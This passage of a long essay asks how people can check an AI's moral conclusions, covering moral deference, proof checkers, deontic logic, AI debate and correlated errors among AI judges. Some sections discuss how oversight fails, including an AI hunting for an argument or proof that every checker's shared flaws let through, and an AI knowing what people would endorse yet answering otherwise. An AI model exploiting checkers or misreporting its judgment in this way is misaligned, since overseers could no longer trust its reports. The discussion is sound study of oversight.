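Suppose a hospital director has a rule for deciding which patients get dialysis first. An AI she knows to be reliable reports that the rule is unfair and recommends another, but she can't see why. If she keeps the old rule until she understands the objection, her patients bear the consequences of her moral independence. Hills's point about moral worth would be a poor excuse for waiting, since it concerns the quality of her action, while the patients care about how they are treated. She could change the rule at once and keep trying to understand the objection.

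Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, is fairly sympathetic to the pessimists, but he accepts that refusing to defer can be reckless if you reasonably believe that someone else is better placed to judge. It matters a great deal whether the director's belief about the AI is reasonable, because if she is wrong, her deference will harm her patients.

### Explanations that are missing and explanations that are impossible

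Knutzen thinks how people keep a moral belief matters more than how they acquire it. Suppose a friend tells you that it would be wrong to hunt arctic foxes to extinction, and you believe her. If her word is still your only reason 20 years later, that is disappointing, because you were supposed to think about the question yourself at some point. Nobody would expect you to do that if she had told you how far the foxes roam.

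If the AI's reasons were unavailable only for now, people could defer to it in the meantime. Mathematicians accepted the Riemann hypothesis before they had an explanation and then began writing guides to the proof, and philosophers might do the same for a moral verdict. But if no human could ever grasp the reasons, people could never make the belief their own. That would be a permanent loss, though on Knutzen's view nobody would be at fault, because the demand to think for oneself applies only to people with the relevant capacities.

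Gopal Sreenivasan's *A plea for moral deference* argues that moral realists should probably expect some moral truths to be beyond many people, and perhaps beyond everyone. If moral truths are independent of us, it would be an enormous coincidence if every ordinary person could grasp all of them, unless something fits morality to human abilities. A constructivist can say that something does, but a realist can't easily. Sreenivasan also thinks deference makes sense even if everyone could in principle learn all of morality, because some people have so far learned more of it than others.

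### When a whole society defers

If Eleanor defers to her friend, millions of other people still think about meat for themselves, and some of them may persuade the friend that she is wrong. Fileva thinks people object to moral deference because many Western societies expect every adult to help find the right answers to moral questions, much as they expect citizens to take part in politics. They don't expect everyone to help with physics. Fileva holds that consulting everyone gives a society a better chance of reaching the truth, partly because a single moral authority might be selfish or overlook something.

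She also thinks a life of deference lacks dignity. In Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, the butler Stevens looks back on decades of trusting an employer who turned out to be misguided. "I can't even say I made my own mistakes", he concludes.

An AI that was more reliable than everyone's combined judgment would weaken Fileva's point about truth, though not her point about dignity. But a society that had handed over its moral thinking would find it hard to notice if the AI later became less reliable. One person's deferring does little to reduce everyone else's ability to notice. So it could be reasonable for each person to defer on a particular question, yet dangerous for everyone to defer on every question.

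### How people respond to AI moral advice

In the experiments described earlier, advice from ChatGPT changed people's judgments about whether to sacrifice one person to save five. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which some participants read such advice with an argument and others read only the recommendation. Participants followed the advice about as readily without an argument as with one, and the same was true when the researchers attributed it to a moral adviser. So people may be deferring to an AI even when its advice includes an argument.

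The researchers also report how plausible the advice seemed to participants who followed it. Such ratings are not evidence that the advice is true, because well-written advice that agrees with what readers already believe will score well whether or not those beliefs are correct.

Covaci (2019) objects that the philosophical examples are unrealistic, because someone who had noticed the moral problem with meat would surely think about it before adopting her friend's view. The experiments suggest that quick deference is not so rare, at least among people answering a survey about strangers. They provide less evidence about people who have struggled with a problem of their own and ask for help as a last resort. Covaci thinks those cases are the better test of what is wrong with deference.

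### AI advisers that inspire instead of instructing

Some philosophers want to design AI moral advisers so that people don't defer to them. *Rage Against the Authority Machines* illustrates the idea with two ways Rahij can let Sonja know that it is raining. He can tell her, in which case she relies on his word, or he can point to the window so that she sees for herself. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, who wrote the paper, want AI advisers to do the equivalent of pointing. An adviser that only gave answers could cause moral deskilling, in which people lose the ability to judge for themselves, as drivers who always use satellite navigation lose their sense of direction. If the adviser then became unavailable, its users would be no better at ethics than before.

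Landes and colleagues favour a Socratic adviser, which questions its users instead of telling them what to do. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed an adviser of this kind, called SocrAI. In *Artificial moral experts*, Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023) defend the design and think it could count as a moral expert, because an expert's job includes helping people see what they have good reason to do. If Eleanor talked to it about eating meat and became a vegetarian for reasons she understood, Hills and Howell would have little to object to.

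Landes and colleagues add that people can learn from an inspiring adviser even if it is unreliable or insincere. In their example, Rahij's joke that Sonja has botched the statistics in her paper leads her to notice a real mistake. Sonja can check her statistics, but in ethics people often have only their own sense of what is convincing, so a skilled questioner could lead them to a false conclusion that they would then regard as their own. A Socratic adviser therefore needs to be trustworthy too, perhaps more so than Google Morals, whose users at least know that they are taking its word.

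A Socratic adviser also couldn't help with the insect verdict as the example describes it. It could ask people why they discount an insect's pain, and some might change their minds. But it couldn't lead them through several million steps, or through concepts they can't form, so they would still have to take its word for the rest.

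## What could check a moral conclusion

People who take an AI's word about insect farming need some way to find out whether it is good at ethics. They have the same problem with human advisers. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), the philosopher Sarah McGrath presented a puzzle for moral realists. If moral questions have objectively correct answers, some people should be better than others at finding them, yet it seems odd to defer to those people in a way that it doesn't seem odd to defer to physicists.

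### McGrath on forecasters, cobblers and moral experts

McGrath thinks that people can pass moral knowledge to one another but have trouble telling who has it. She explained why with several comparisons in *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast. You can find out how reliable a weather app is by going outside, without knowing any meteorology. Cobblers may have different theories about how to make shoes, but any customer can tell whose shoes are comfortable and last for years. But if Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, disagree about a moral question, people have to use their own moral judgment to decide which of them is more reliable, so the check isn't independent.

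Pierson pointed out that someone with terrible moral judgment will pick advisers who share it, whereas someone with a terrible sense of direction can still find out who has a good one by seeing who gets lost.

Checking the qualifications of whoever reached a moral conclusion doesn't help much. Singer proposed that a moral expert is someone who reasons well, understands moral concepts, knows the main theories and the relevant facts, and has time to think. McGrath replied that undergraduates who paid attention in an introductory course would qualify, and that professors who easily meet the standard still disagree about all kinds of moral questions. A current language model would probably meet the standard too.

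We know that training in physics works because physicists' predictions come true, but we have no similar evidence about training in ethics. Some philosophers still defend their expertise by comparing it with that of mathematicians and physicists. As Rini describes in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, they argue that because ordinary people's mistakes about physics cast no doubt on physicists, ordinary people's unreliable moral intuitions should cast no doubt on philosophers. In the experiments with trolley cases, however, the order of the cases still influenced philosophers' judgments despite their training.

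*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a different solution to McGrath's puzzle. On this account, moral deference seems suspicious because it resembles deferring to an epistemic peer, someone no better placed to judge than you are. It is like taking a friend's word about the weather while you are both looking out of the same window. If this is right, deferring to an AI should stop seeming strange once people know it is better placed than they are, but they would still need a way to find that out.

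McGrath herself thinks that ethics differs from weather forecasting only in degree. If moral philosophers all came to agree after some breakthrough, people might reasonably treat them as experts. Social unrest is also some evidence that a society is unjust, but it is weak evidence, because people have quietly put up with some injustices for centuries. It would not help check the insect verdict, because crickets can't protest how they are treated.

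### What a proof checker has and ethics lacks

A program can check a proof because mathematicians have already supplied four things:

- axioms that nearly all of them accept
- an exact language in which to write every statement
- rules that settle whether each step is correct
- a statement of the theorem whose meaning is fixed

Ethicists have no shared axioms, write in ordinary language, and would argue over any formal definition of "morally worse". They also lack agreed rules of inference, which is more surprising because one might expect logic to be the same for every subject.

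Deontic logic is the logic of "ought". Suppose that Ben has promised to help a friend move house. He ought to help. It ought to be the case that if he helps, he doesn't apologise for failing to. If he doesn't help, he ought to apologise. In fact, he doesn't help. All four claims could easily be true. But if we translate them into standard deontic logic in the most obvious way, the first two imply that Ben ought not to apologise, and the last two imply that he ought to. Standard deontic logic rules out conflicting obligations, so a checker would report a contradiction.

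Logicians have resolved this contradiction in several ways. In one system, "Ben ought to apologise, given that he didn't help" is true if he apologises in all the best situations in which he didn't help. The best situations overall are ones in which he helps and has nothing to apologise for, so the contradiction disappears. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) presents a framework that lets users choose among many such logics, because the search for the most suitable one is still open. Only some of these logics allow conflicting obligations.

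A checker could therefore pass an AI's moral argument under one logic and reject it under another. Mathematicians have a milder version of this problem, since a minority, the intuitionists, reject some standard forms of inference. But mathematicians can see from a list of axioms which theorems depend on those inferences. Choosing a deontic logic is harder because it involves deciding whether people can have conflicting duties, which is itself a moral question. At the least, people would have to choose the logic before the AI started work. Otherwise the AI could pick whichever one suited its conclusion.

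### What moral claims are true of

What could check a moral conclusion also depends on what makes moral claims true. Suppose they describe facts that are independent of people and that no scientific instrument can detect. *Epistemology Moral* (2014) describes the view that people know such facts through a moral sense, much as they know colours through vision. Scientists can test someone's colour vision by measuring the wavelengths of the light she sees, but they could test her moral sense only by comparing it with other people's. An AI with a better moral sense than ours would therefore be hard to distinguish from one with a defective moral sense, because both would disagree with us.

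If moral facts are natural facts, scientists could check more. Suppose one practice is morally worse than another exactly when it causes more suffering. Biologists could then study whether crickets feel pain, farmers could count the crickets, and a calculation might show whether the crickets' total suffering exceeds the suffering in a war. Measuring suffering across species would be extremely difficult, but people would know what they were trying to measure. A philosopher who also cares about rights would object that they had measured the wrong thing, so the measurements would check the verdict only for people who already accepted the theory.

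On the third view, moral truths are what people would endorse after ideal reflection, so checking a moral conclusion would mean predicting what they would endorse. Constructivists often describe a procedure for this reflection. In one that Gibert mentions, a person asks whether everyone could adopt her principle. "I will break promises when it suits me" fails because nobody would then trust promises, so nobody could make one. Others can check her reasoning for mistakes, which is closer to checking a proof than anything the other two views provide. McGrath argues that if there is a right way to follow the procedure, some people will be better at it than others, and the same could be true of AIs. But constructivists disagree about which procedure to use.

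### A machine-checked argument for universal rights

Some researchers have already put a serious moral argument into a proof assistant. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive universal rights from the bare fact that people act for purposes. Leaving out some intermediate steps, he argued:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
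4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to freedom and well-being.
6. So everyone who acts for purposes has a right to freedom and well-being.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, encoded the argument in Isabelle. They had to deal with the word "I", which refers to a different person whenever a different person says it. They represented the meaning of a sentence, φ, as a function of a context c, which consists of a speaker and the world she is in. They count a sentence as valid if it is true in every context:

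`∀c. φ c (World c)`

"I am the person speaking" passes this test because it is true whoever says it, although each speaker uses it to say something different. Gewirth held that the move from "I" in step 5 to "everyone" in step 6 is purely logical, and this definition gives one way it could be. If "I have a right to freedom and well-being, if I act for purposes" is true whoever says it, then every purposive agent who could say it has that right.

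Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also tested whether their "ought" had become trivial, just as the Riemann hypothesis would become trivial with ℂ in place of ℕ. If their definitions implied that whatever happens ought to happen, anyone could prove any number of worthless moral theorems. They used Nitpick, a program that searches for counterexamples, which found a case where something happens that isn't obligatory. So their definitions don't have that fault, though they could have others.

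Formalizing Gewirth's argument in Isabelle revealed some minor problems, which the researchers fixed. They wanted to find out whether the reasoning is valid, not whether his theory is better than its rivals. The most controversial part is the move from step 4 to step 5. Alasdair MacIntyre objected that needing something is different from having a right to it. No rule of logic can produce a conclusion about rights from premises that don't mention them, so anyone formalizing the argument has to add a premise or definition that connects needs to rights. MacIntyre could accept every inference that Isabelle checked and still reject that addition.

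A formal check therefore certifies that a conclusion follows from certain premises under certain definitions. Isabelle is very unlikely to make a mistake about this. But nobody knows how often a formal definition of "right" or "ought" fails to capture what people mean, and any disputed moral judgments remain among the premises, where people can at least see them. (The computer scientist András Kornai has proposed Gewirth's principle as a way to make AI safe, since an AI that recognized itself and humans as agents would contradict itself if it violated their rights. An AI that rejected the added premise could violate them without contradicting itself.)

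### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers usually test a moral theory by trying to reach reflective equilibrium. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, describes the process in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026). A philosopher proposes a general principle, tries it on particular cases, and revises the principle or her intuitions until they fit together. She gives her intuitions some weight but could abandon any one of them. She also cares whether the principle is simple and appealing in itself.

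Suppose that Ruth and Omar both believe that equal amounts of pain matter equally, that cricket farms cause more pain than any current war, and that the wars are nevertheless worse because of the pain they cause. Ruth resolves the conflict by deciding that the farms are worse, and Omar resolves it by deciding that a cricket's pain matters less than an equal amount of human pain. Both now have consistent beliefs, but consistency doesn't determine which of them is right.

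Reflective equilibrium can show that a person's moral views are coherent, but it starts from the moral judgments that people dispute. To find its error rate, we would need to know how often coherent moral views are false. If there is a single moral truth and two people reach incompatible equilibria, at least one of them is wrong, but we can't tell which. Defenders of the method may answer that Ruth and Omar stopped too soon. The more demanding form of the method also requires people to consider rival theories and the arguments for them, which might bring Ruth and Omar closer together. But they might still disagree, since Carlsmith notes that philosophers can differ over which way of harmonizing their views to endorse.

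An AI could help Ruth and Omar find conflicts they had missed. It might also report that the insect verdict is part of the most coherent set of beliefs available to them. But if that set depended on concepts they can't form, they couldn't see how well it fitted together.

### A track record on cases people can settle

The imaginary AI that got 990 out of 1,000 moral questions right was scored on the assumption that people's settled judgments are correct. Its record shows that it shares those judgments. The record gives a fairly precise error rate for questions of the same kind, but not for questions that people can't settle, such as the one about insects.

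McGrath suggests a way to build a more useful record. If you and a friend have often disagreed about moral questions, and after further thought or experience you have usually come to agree with her, it may be reasonable to think that she is more likely to be right about your current disagreements. The record consists of past disagreements in which you now think she was right and you were wrong.

The obvious danger with an AI is that people accept its conclusion because it persuaded them. Researchers could avoid this by having the AI put its answers in a sealed file. Suppose it disagrees with a group of people about 40 questions, and after thinking about them for two years without consulting it, they agree with its answer to 30. That would be impressive if they had rarely changed their minds about questions on which they agreed with the AI at first. If they had also changed their minds about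 three-quarters of those, the result would show only that they change their minds often.

A record like this still relies on people's later judgments being better than their earlier ones, and two years of reflection may not be enough to correct an error that a whole society shares. It also can't include questions that people can't work out for themselves, however long they think. But it would be better evidence than a perfect score on easy questions, and its error rate would be measurable by a standard that matters to people who trust their own considered judgment.

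### Testing a model on past moral change

A model's moral conclusions could also be compared with how moral views changed over centuries. Suppose developers trained a model only on texts written before 1700 and asked it about slavery, marital rape and cruelty to animals. If it condemned all three, it would have reached moral views that most people adopted only much later.

McGrath mentions that Jeremy Bentham was ahead of his time about animals and John Stuart Mill about women. Both were utilitarians, and Pierson asked whether this suggests that utilitarians are moral experts. McGrath agreed that it would count in their favour, but wanted to see how Kantians and virtue ethicists had done on the same questions. She also imagined a utilitarian who cites this record to defend cutting up one healthy patient to save five others. He says his opponents may think this is wrong, but only because utilitarians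 are ahead of their time again. We can't tell from the record whether a shocking new conclusion is another discovery or a case where the theory fails.

The historical test has other difficulties. Old texts contain minority views, so the model might repeat an early opponent of slavery instead of working out the conclusion itself. There are also few large moral changes to test it on. If the model were wrong about a quarter of such questions, it would still have about a 6% chance of getting all ten right on a ten-question test. And a model that always favoured reform would do very well unless the test included reforms that people later regretted, such as the compulsory sterilization laws of the early 20th century.

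A model that passed a fair version of the test would have shown that it could reach a later period's morality from an earlier one's. Counting this as success assumes that the later morality is better. Few people now would dispute that assumption in the case of slavery. But if the people who build a test are wrong about how insects should be treated, a model that gave the correct answer would be marked wrong.

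### Debate before a human judge

AI safety researchers have proposed having two AIs argue opposite sides of a question while a person decides which one wins. The researchers hope the person can judge an argument she could not check alone, because each AI improves its chance of winning by pointing out the other's mistakes.

Debate works best when an argument is long but each step is simple. Suppose the critic claims that an argument with four million steps contains an error. The defender states what the first two million steps have established, and the critic must say whether the error comes before or after that point. They repeat this with whichever half the critic picks, and after 22 rounds only one step is left for the judge to check. A faulty argument will lose if the critic can always locate an error and the judge can always assess a single step.

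A proof checker can already test every step of a formal argument, so debate would be more useful for premises and for reasoning that nobody has formalized. Such a debate might narrow to a single claim, such as that a cricket's pain matters a thousandth as much as a person's. The judge can't verify that the way she would verify a step in algebra. She has to rely on her own moral judgment and on how persuasive she finds the two AIs. If the claim uses a concept she lacks, she can't assess it at all.

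A debate therefore shows that a critic couldn't convince the judge there was a mistake. Researchers could measure how often judges reach the right answer on questions with known answers, but that rate might not hold for moral questions that people can't settle. Since AI is already more persuasive than champion debaters, judges may be easiest to mislead on the questions they know least about.

### AI judgments of research that has no checker

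Safety research provides some evidence about how well AI can judge work that nobody can check mechanically. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to find out why a defence that does well in tests fails against new attacks. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

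The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, a researcher who was strongly confident after the discussion had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. Other researchers scored the same proposal higher an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, narrowly better than chance. No other model did clearly better than guessing. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

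Models do much better at research when they can measure the results. In the TasteVal benchmark, a model designs a series of experiments on a given problem and a separate program writes the code. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) found that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task, though the true figure could plausibly be from 1.15 to 4.37. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken the lead, though some of the tasks may have leaked and the benchmark may mainly test experimental design. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had automated researchers work on ten faults that benchmarks can measure, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods the automated researchers found significantly reduced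 these faults.

TASTE measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which proposals are better, so its results don't establish that AI has poor judgment wherever there is no checker. A model with better judgment than the researchers would lose marks whenever it correctly disagreed with them. A commenter on the forum LessWrong also calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. Any benchmark of disputed moral questions would have the same weakness, because people would have to supply the answers.

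Other evidence suggests that the models did judge badly. Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's estimate of which was better by up to 25 percentage points. The order has nothing to do with quality, so we can recognize this as an error without knowing which proposal is better. Similar tests could find faults in an AI's moral judgment, though an AI could pass them all and still be consistently mistaken.

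TASTE also provides some evidence about debate, though its debaters were human. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. Researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues outside their pair 53% of the time before discussion and 49% afterwards, both close to chance. Among preferences held with strong confidence, the figure was 59% before and 68% after. So discussion seems to have helped mainly when people could also tell which of their judgments to trust. Some of the disagreements it settled came from simple misreadings, which a moral debate could also clear up. Others were about how well a technique would work, which somebody could eventually settle by trying it.

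### Predicting what people will endorse

An AI could instead predict which moral views people will hold after they have thought about a question properly. Researchers could test this fairly rigorously. For example, they could seal the AI's predictions in a file, ask 200 citizens to spend six months on 50 hard moral questions, and then count how many predictions were right. This would give an error rate without requiring the researchers to know the correct moral answers. They would still need a view about what good reflection is, because they would have to decide who takes part, which experts to invite, and how much time to allow.

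Carlsmith wants AIs to be able to do something close to this. He calls it human-like philosophy, meaning philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. He thinks it matters because philosophy is how people extend their concepts to unfamiliar cases. For example, people learned to use the word "cruelty" about the treatment of dogs, horses and each other, and it is not obvious how to apply it to a trillion crickets. AIs will face many such cases, and humans won't be able to settle all of them in advance.

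Carlsmith separates the ability to do this kind of philosophy from the disposition to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to have the ability eventually, though he thinks it might be important to have it sooner. He worries more about disposition, since an AI might know what people would endorse on reflection and base its answers on something else. He sees this as a form of the more general problem of getting AIs to do their best work on questions where people can't easily evaluate the results. Ethics may be an especially hard case, because it is difficult to evaluate and because the right kind of reflection may be specific to humans instead of objectively correct. But he rejects the idea that an AI's values must be exactly right, as they would have to be if it were going to rule the universe.

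TASTE offers a small sign that getting models to use an ability can be part of the problem. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 affected pairs, so the models could apparently judge better than they had been. The researchers could discover this only because they had people's preferences to compare with the models' judgments.

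Even a perfect predictor of what people would endorse might not be a good guide to moral truth. In 1750 a forecaster could have correctly predicted that English lawyers would still accept Hale's rule after another 50 years of thought. A constructivist can say that those lawyers weren't reflecting under ideal conditions, but then tests on real people are weaker evidence of what people would endorse under those conditions. A realist can say that people might reflect perfectly and still be wrong.

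Someone who is unsure about metaethics should discount the prediction accordingly. Suppose she is 40% confident that moral truths are whatever people would endorse after ideal reflection, and thinks their endorsement would be no evidence on any other view. She gives the insect verdict a 1% chance of being true. If she then learned for certain that people would endorse it after such reflection, she should raise that chance to about 41%.

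But she couldn't learn this from the citizens' assembly, because the AI's record there would only include predictions about people who can follow the arguments they are considering. To test its prediction about the insect verdict, researchers would need citizens who could follow several million steps and form concepts that no human has.

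## Agreement among checkers and agreement among AI judges

If people cannot check an AI's moral conclusion themselves, they could ask whether other AIs agree with it. Mathematicians similarly ran the Riemann proof through several checkers. But a second opinion adds confidence only to the extent that its errors are independent of those in the first. If both would make the same errors, asking for the second is like buying another copy of the morning paper to check that what the first says is true, an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein.

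In the earlier calculation, the verdict of an AI that errs on 1% of questions raised the chance that the insect verdict is true from 1% to 50%. Suppose a second AI with the same error rate agrees. If its errors are independent of the first AI's, the chance rises to 99%. But if it repeats half of the first AI's errors, the chance rises only to about 67%. Of 10,000 claims that each have a 1% chance of being true, the first AI would endorse 99 false ones, and the second would endorse about 50 of those, along with nearly all of the 100 true ones.

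### When more agreement is worse

Suppose three judges each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 72.9% of questions and all three are wrong on 0.1%. A unanimous verdict is therefore right about 99.9% of the time (72.9/73.0).

Now suppose that 5% of questions mislead all three judges, perhaps because the judges learned the same falsehood. If each is still right 90% of the time overall, each must be right on about 94.7% of the other questions. Out of 1,000 questions, they are unanimously right on about 808 and unanimously wrong on the 50 misleading ones, so the probability that a unanimous verdict is right falls to 0.94.

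With ten judges, the probability that a unanimous verdict is right falls further, to about 0.92. The judges are unanimously right on only 553 questions, because any of them may make a mistake, but they are still unanimously wrong on the same 50 misleading questions. With 50 judges, the probability would be about 0.56. But a nine-to-one verdict would almost certainly be right, because nobody dissents on a misleading question. The decline is less steep if many questions are so easy that everyone gets them right, but the probability that a unanimous verdict is right can't rise above 0.95, however many judges there are.

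Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed the same effect in police identity parades. They took witnesses' error rates from experiments and assumed that 1% of parades are biased, and that in those parades 90% of witnesses pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, confidence in the suspect's guilt begins to fall after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. The Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, acquitted a defendant if all 23 judges condemned him. The Talmud explains that time must be left for new arguments in his defence, but Gunn and colleagues show that the rule also makes statistical sense.

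They found a similar limit in computing. Each round of the prime test described earlier uses a new random base and misses a non-prime at most a quarter of the time, so 64 rounds should reduce the risk of error to at most 1 in 2¹²⁸. But a stray memory fault could make the program accept every number, and the chance of such a fault over a month is more than 2⁸⁰ times as high. Running more rounds on the same machine doesn't reduce that risk.

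### Separately written checkers

In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification, and Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and most of the others failed on fewer than one input in a thousand. But 1,255 of the inputs caused two or more programs to fail, far more than independence would predict, and two inputs caused eight programs to fail. Some of the students had made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds.

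Lean's checkers could have the same problem. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website, compares them on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. It had five separate checkers in February, when Bailey and Breitner (2026) discussed it online. By late November it had 36 entries, including one in COBOL, though some are variants of others. The Lean developers point out that disagreements between two independent checkers expose bugs that neither would have caught alone.

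Some of the checkers are more independent than others. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2023) describes its checker as a direct port of the official kernel's code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* says the checker therefore probably shares some of the official kernel's bugs. So its acceptance of the Riemann proof added less confidence than nanoda's did.

Checkers that look unrelated can also make the same error. In late November, nine entries accepted at least one invalid proof, and six of them, apparently from four separate projects, accepted the same one. Each project had accepted only a few of the 97 invalid proofs, so if their errors were independent, the chance of all four accepting the same one would be below 1 in 10,000. The official kernel, nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean accepted none. But developers can fix a checker once they know which test it fails, so a perfect score is only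 weak evidence that a checker has no undiscovered faults.

The two bugs that let July's false Collatz disproof through were unrelated. Unrelated bugs should rarely coincide by accident, but an AI that keeps searching for a proof every checker will accept could find a case where they do. Similarly, an AI that searches for arguments every judge will accept could find one where the judges' errors coincide.

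Even the six kernels that accepted the short Riemann proof had some things in common. They implement the same logic, so if Lean's rules and axioms were contradictory, even a kernel without bugs would accept a proof of a false statement. Checkers outside Lean also usually read the proof from a file that one export tool produces. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes a kernel that recomputes some of the details in this file, but that kernel still has to read the file. Every kernel also checks a proof against the statement it is given, so none would have detected ℂ in place of ℕ in the statement itself.

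Lean's *Comparator*, a program for judging proofs from untrusted authors, comes with a list of what users still have to trust, including the file that contains the statement to be proved. Adding nanoda as a second kernel relaxes one of these requirements, because only one of the two kernels then has to be correct. Mathematicians can examine the other items on the list, but nobody has a similar list of what language models share.

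### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. In a second comparison, of 349 models, such pairs agreed 42% of the time, against 13% for random choices. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

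Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend. They also found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models that make mistakes like their own. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked a small Qwen model's answers correct more often than those of a large Meta model, although the Meta model scored higher (51% to 41%) on a version of the test with an answer key.

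When AI models share errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

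Statisticians treat a group of *n* judges as equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the judges always err together. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven companies. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the answer that most of 100 people had given was counted as correct. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise this number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

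All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, close to the figure for ten judges in the worked example. Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to between 4 and 5.8 independent judges on such tasks. This comparison favors people, because an error that most of them make counts as correct.

Newer models' errors are still correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges based on smaller models were much less accurate but provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The insect calculation assumed a similar correlation, about 0.5, in the case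 where the second AI repeated half of the first one's errors.

Some of this correlation may come from faulty answer keys. Suppose three judges are each right 96% of the time, with independent errors, but the key is wrong on 4% of the questions. On those questions, the judges will usually agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. They will then appear to be about 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.46, even though their actual errors are uncorrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mistakes to the key barely changed the correlation for the smaller models, but those models make many more errors of their own.

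Forecasting questions avoid faulty answer keys because events supply the answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between three models on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, though on different questions. Some of the models' correlation is shared bad luck, since two excellent forecasters can both give 90% to something that then doesn't happen.

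### Agreement on moral questions

Researchers can measure how often models agree about ethics, but they can't measure shared moral errors without an answer key that everyone accepts. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), leading models agreed with one another on 91% of moral judgments, slightly more than the 88% agreement among people. Models and people often reached the same verdict for different moral reasons. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), pairs of models gave the same verdict on only 63% to 77% of identical scenarios. How much models agree probably depends on the questions and on how many answers they can choose from.

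Models also respond alike to requests that have no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for metaphors about time and repeatedly got "time is a river". Across 100 open-ended requests, the average similarity in meaning between different models' responses was 71% to 82%. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reply that much of this similarity comes from answering the same request, though some remains after they account for that. They also dispute the first paper's claim that the metaphors fall into two clusters. The evidence that models write alike is therefore weaker than the evidence that they make the same mistakes.

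### Why models err together

The most obvious cause is shared training text. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) notes that many developers use overlapping collections of web pages and similar training and fine-tuning methods. A moral mistake that is common on the web will appear many times in every model's training text. Developers then adjust their models using people's ratings of answers, and if the raters share a moral outlook, their ratings will push different models in the same direction.

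Models also learn from text that other models wrote, which Jiang and colleagues suggest as a possible cause of the similarity they found. Like lean4lean, a model trained on another's answers may copy the original's errors. In *RoPoLL* (2026), AI judges' scores had a correlation of 0.71 on a dataset that GPT-4 had labelled and 0.49 on two that people had labelled. This hints at such copying, but the datasets differ in other ways too.

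Nobody has shown how much each cause contributes. Hossain and colleagues gave three small models extra training of the kind developers use to teach preferences, and the correlation between the models' errors fell from 0.17 to 0.15. This is weak evidence that such training isn't the only cause, but the experiment was too small to support strong conclusions about the largest models. In Kohli's main test, the difficulty of the questions explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

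### Making AI judges more independent

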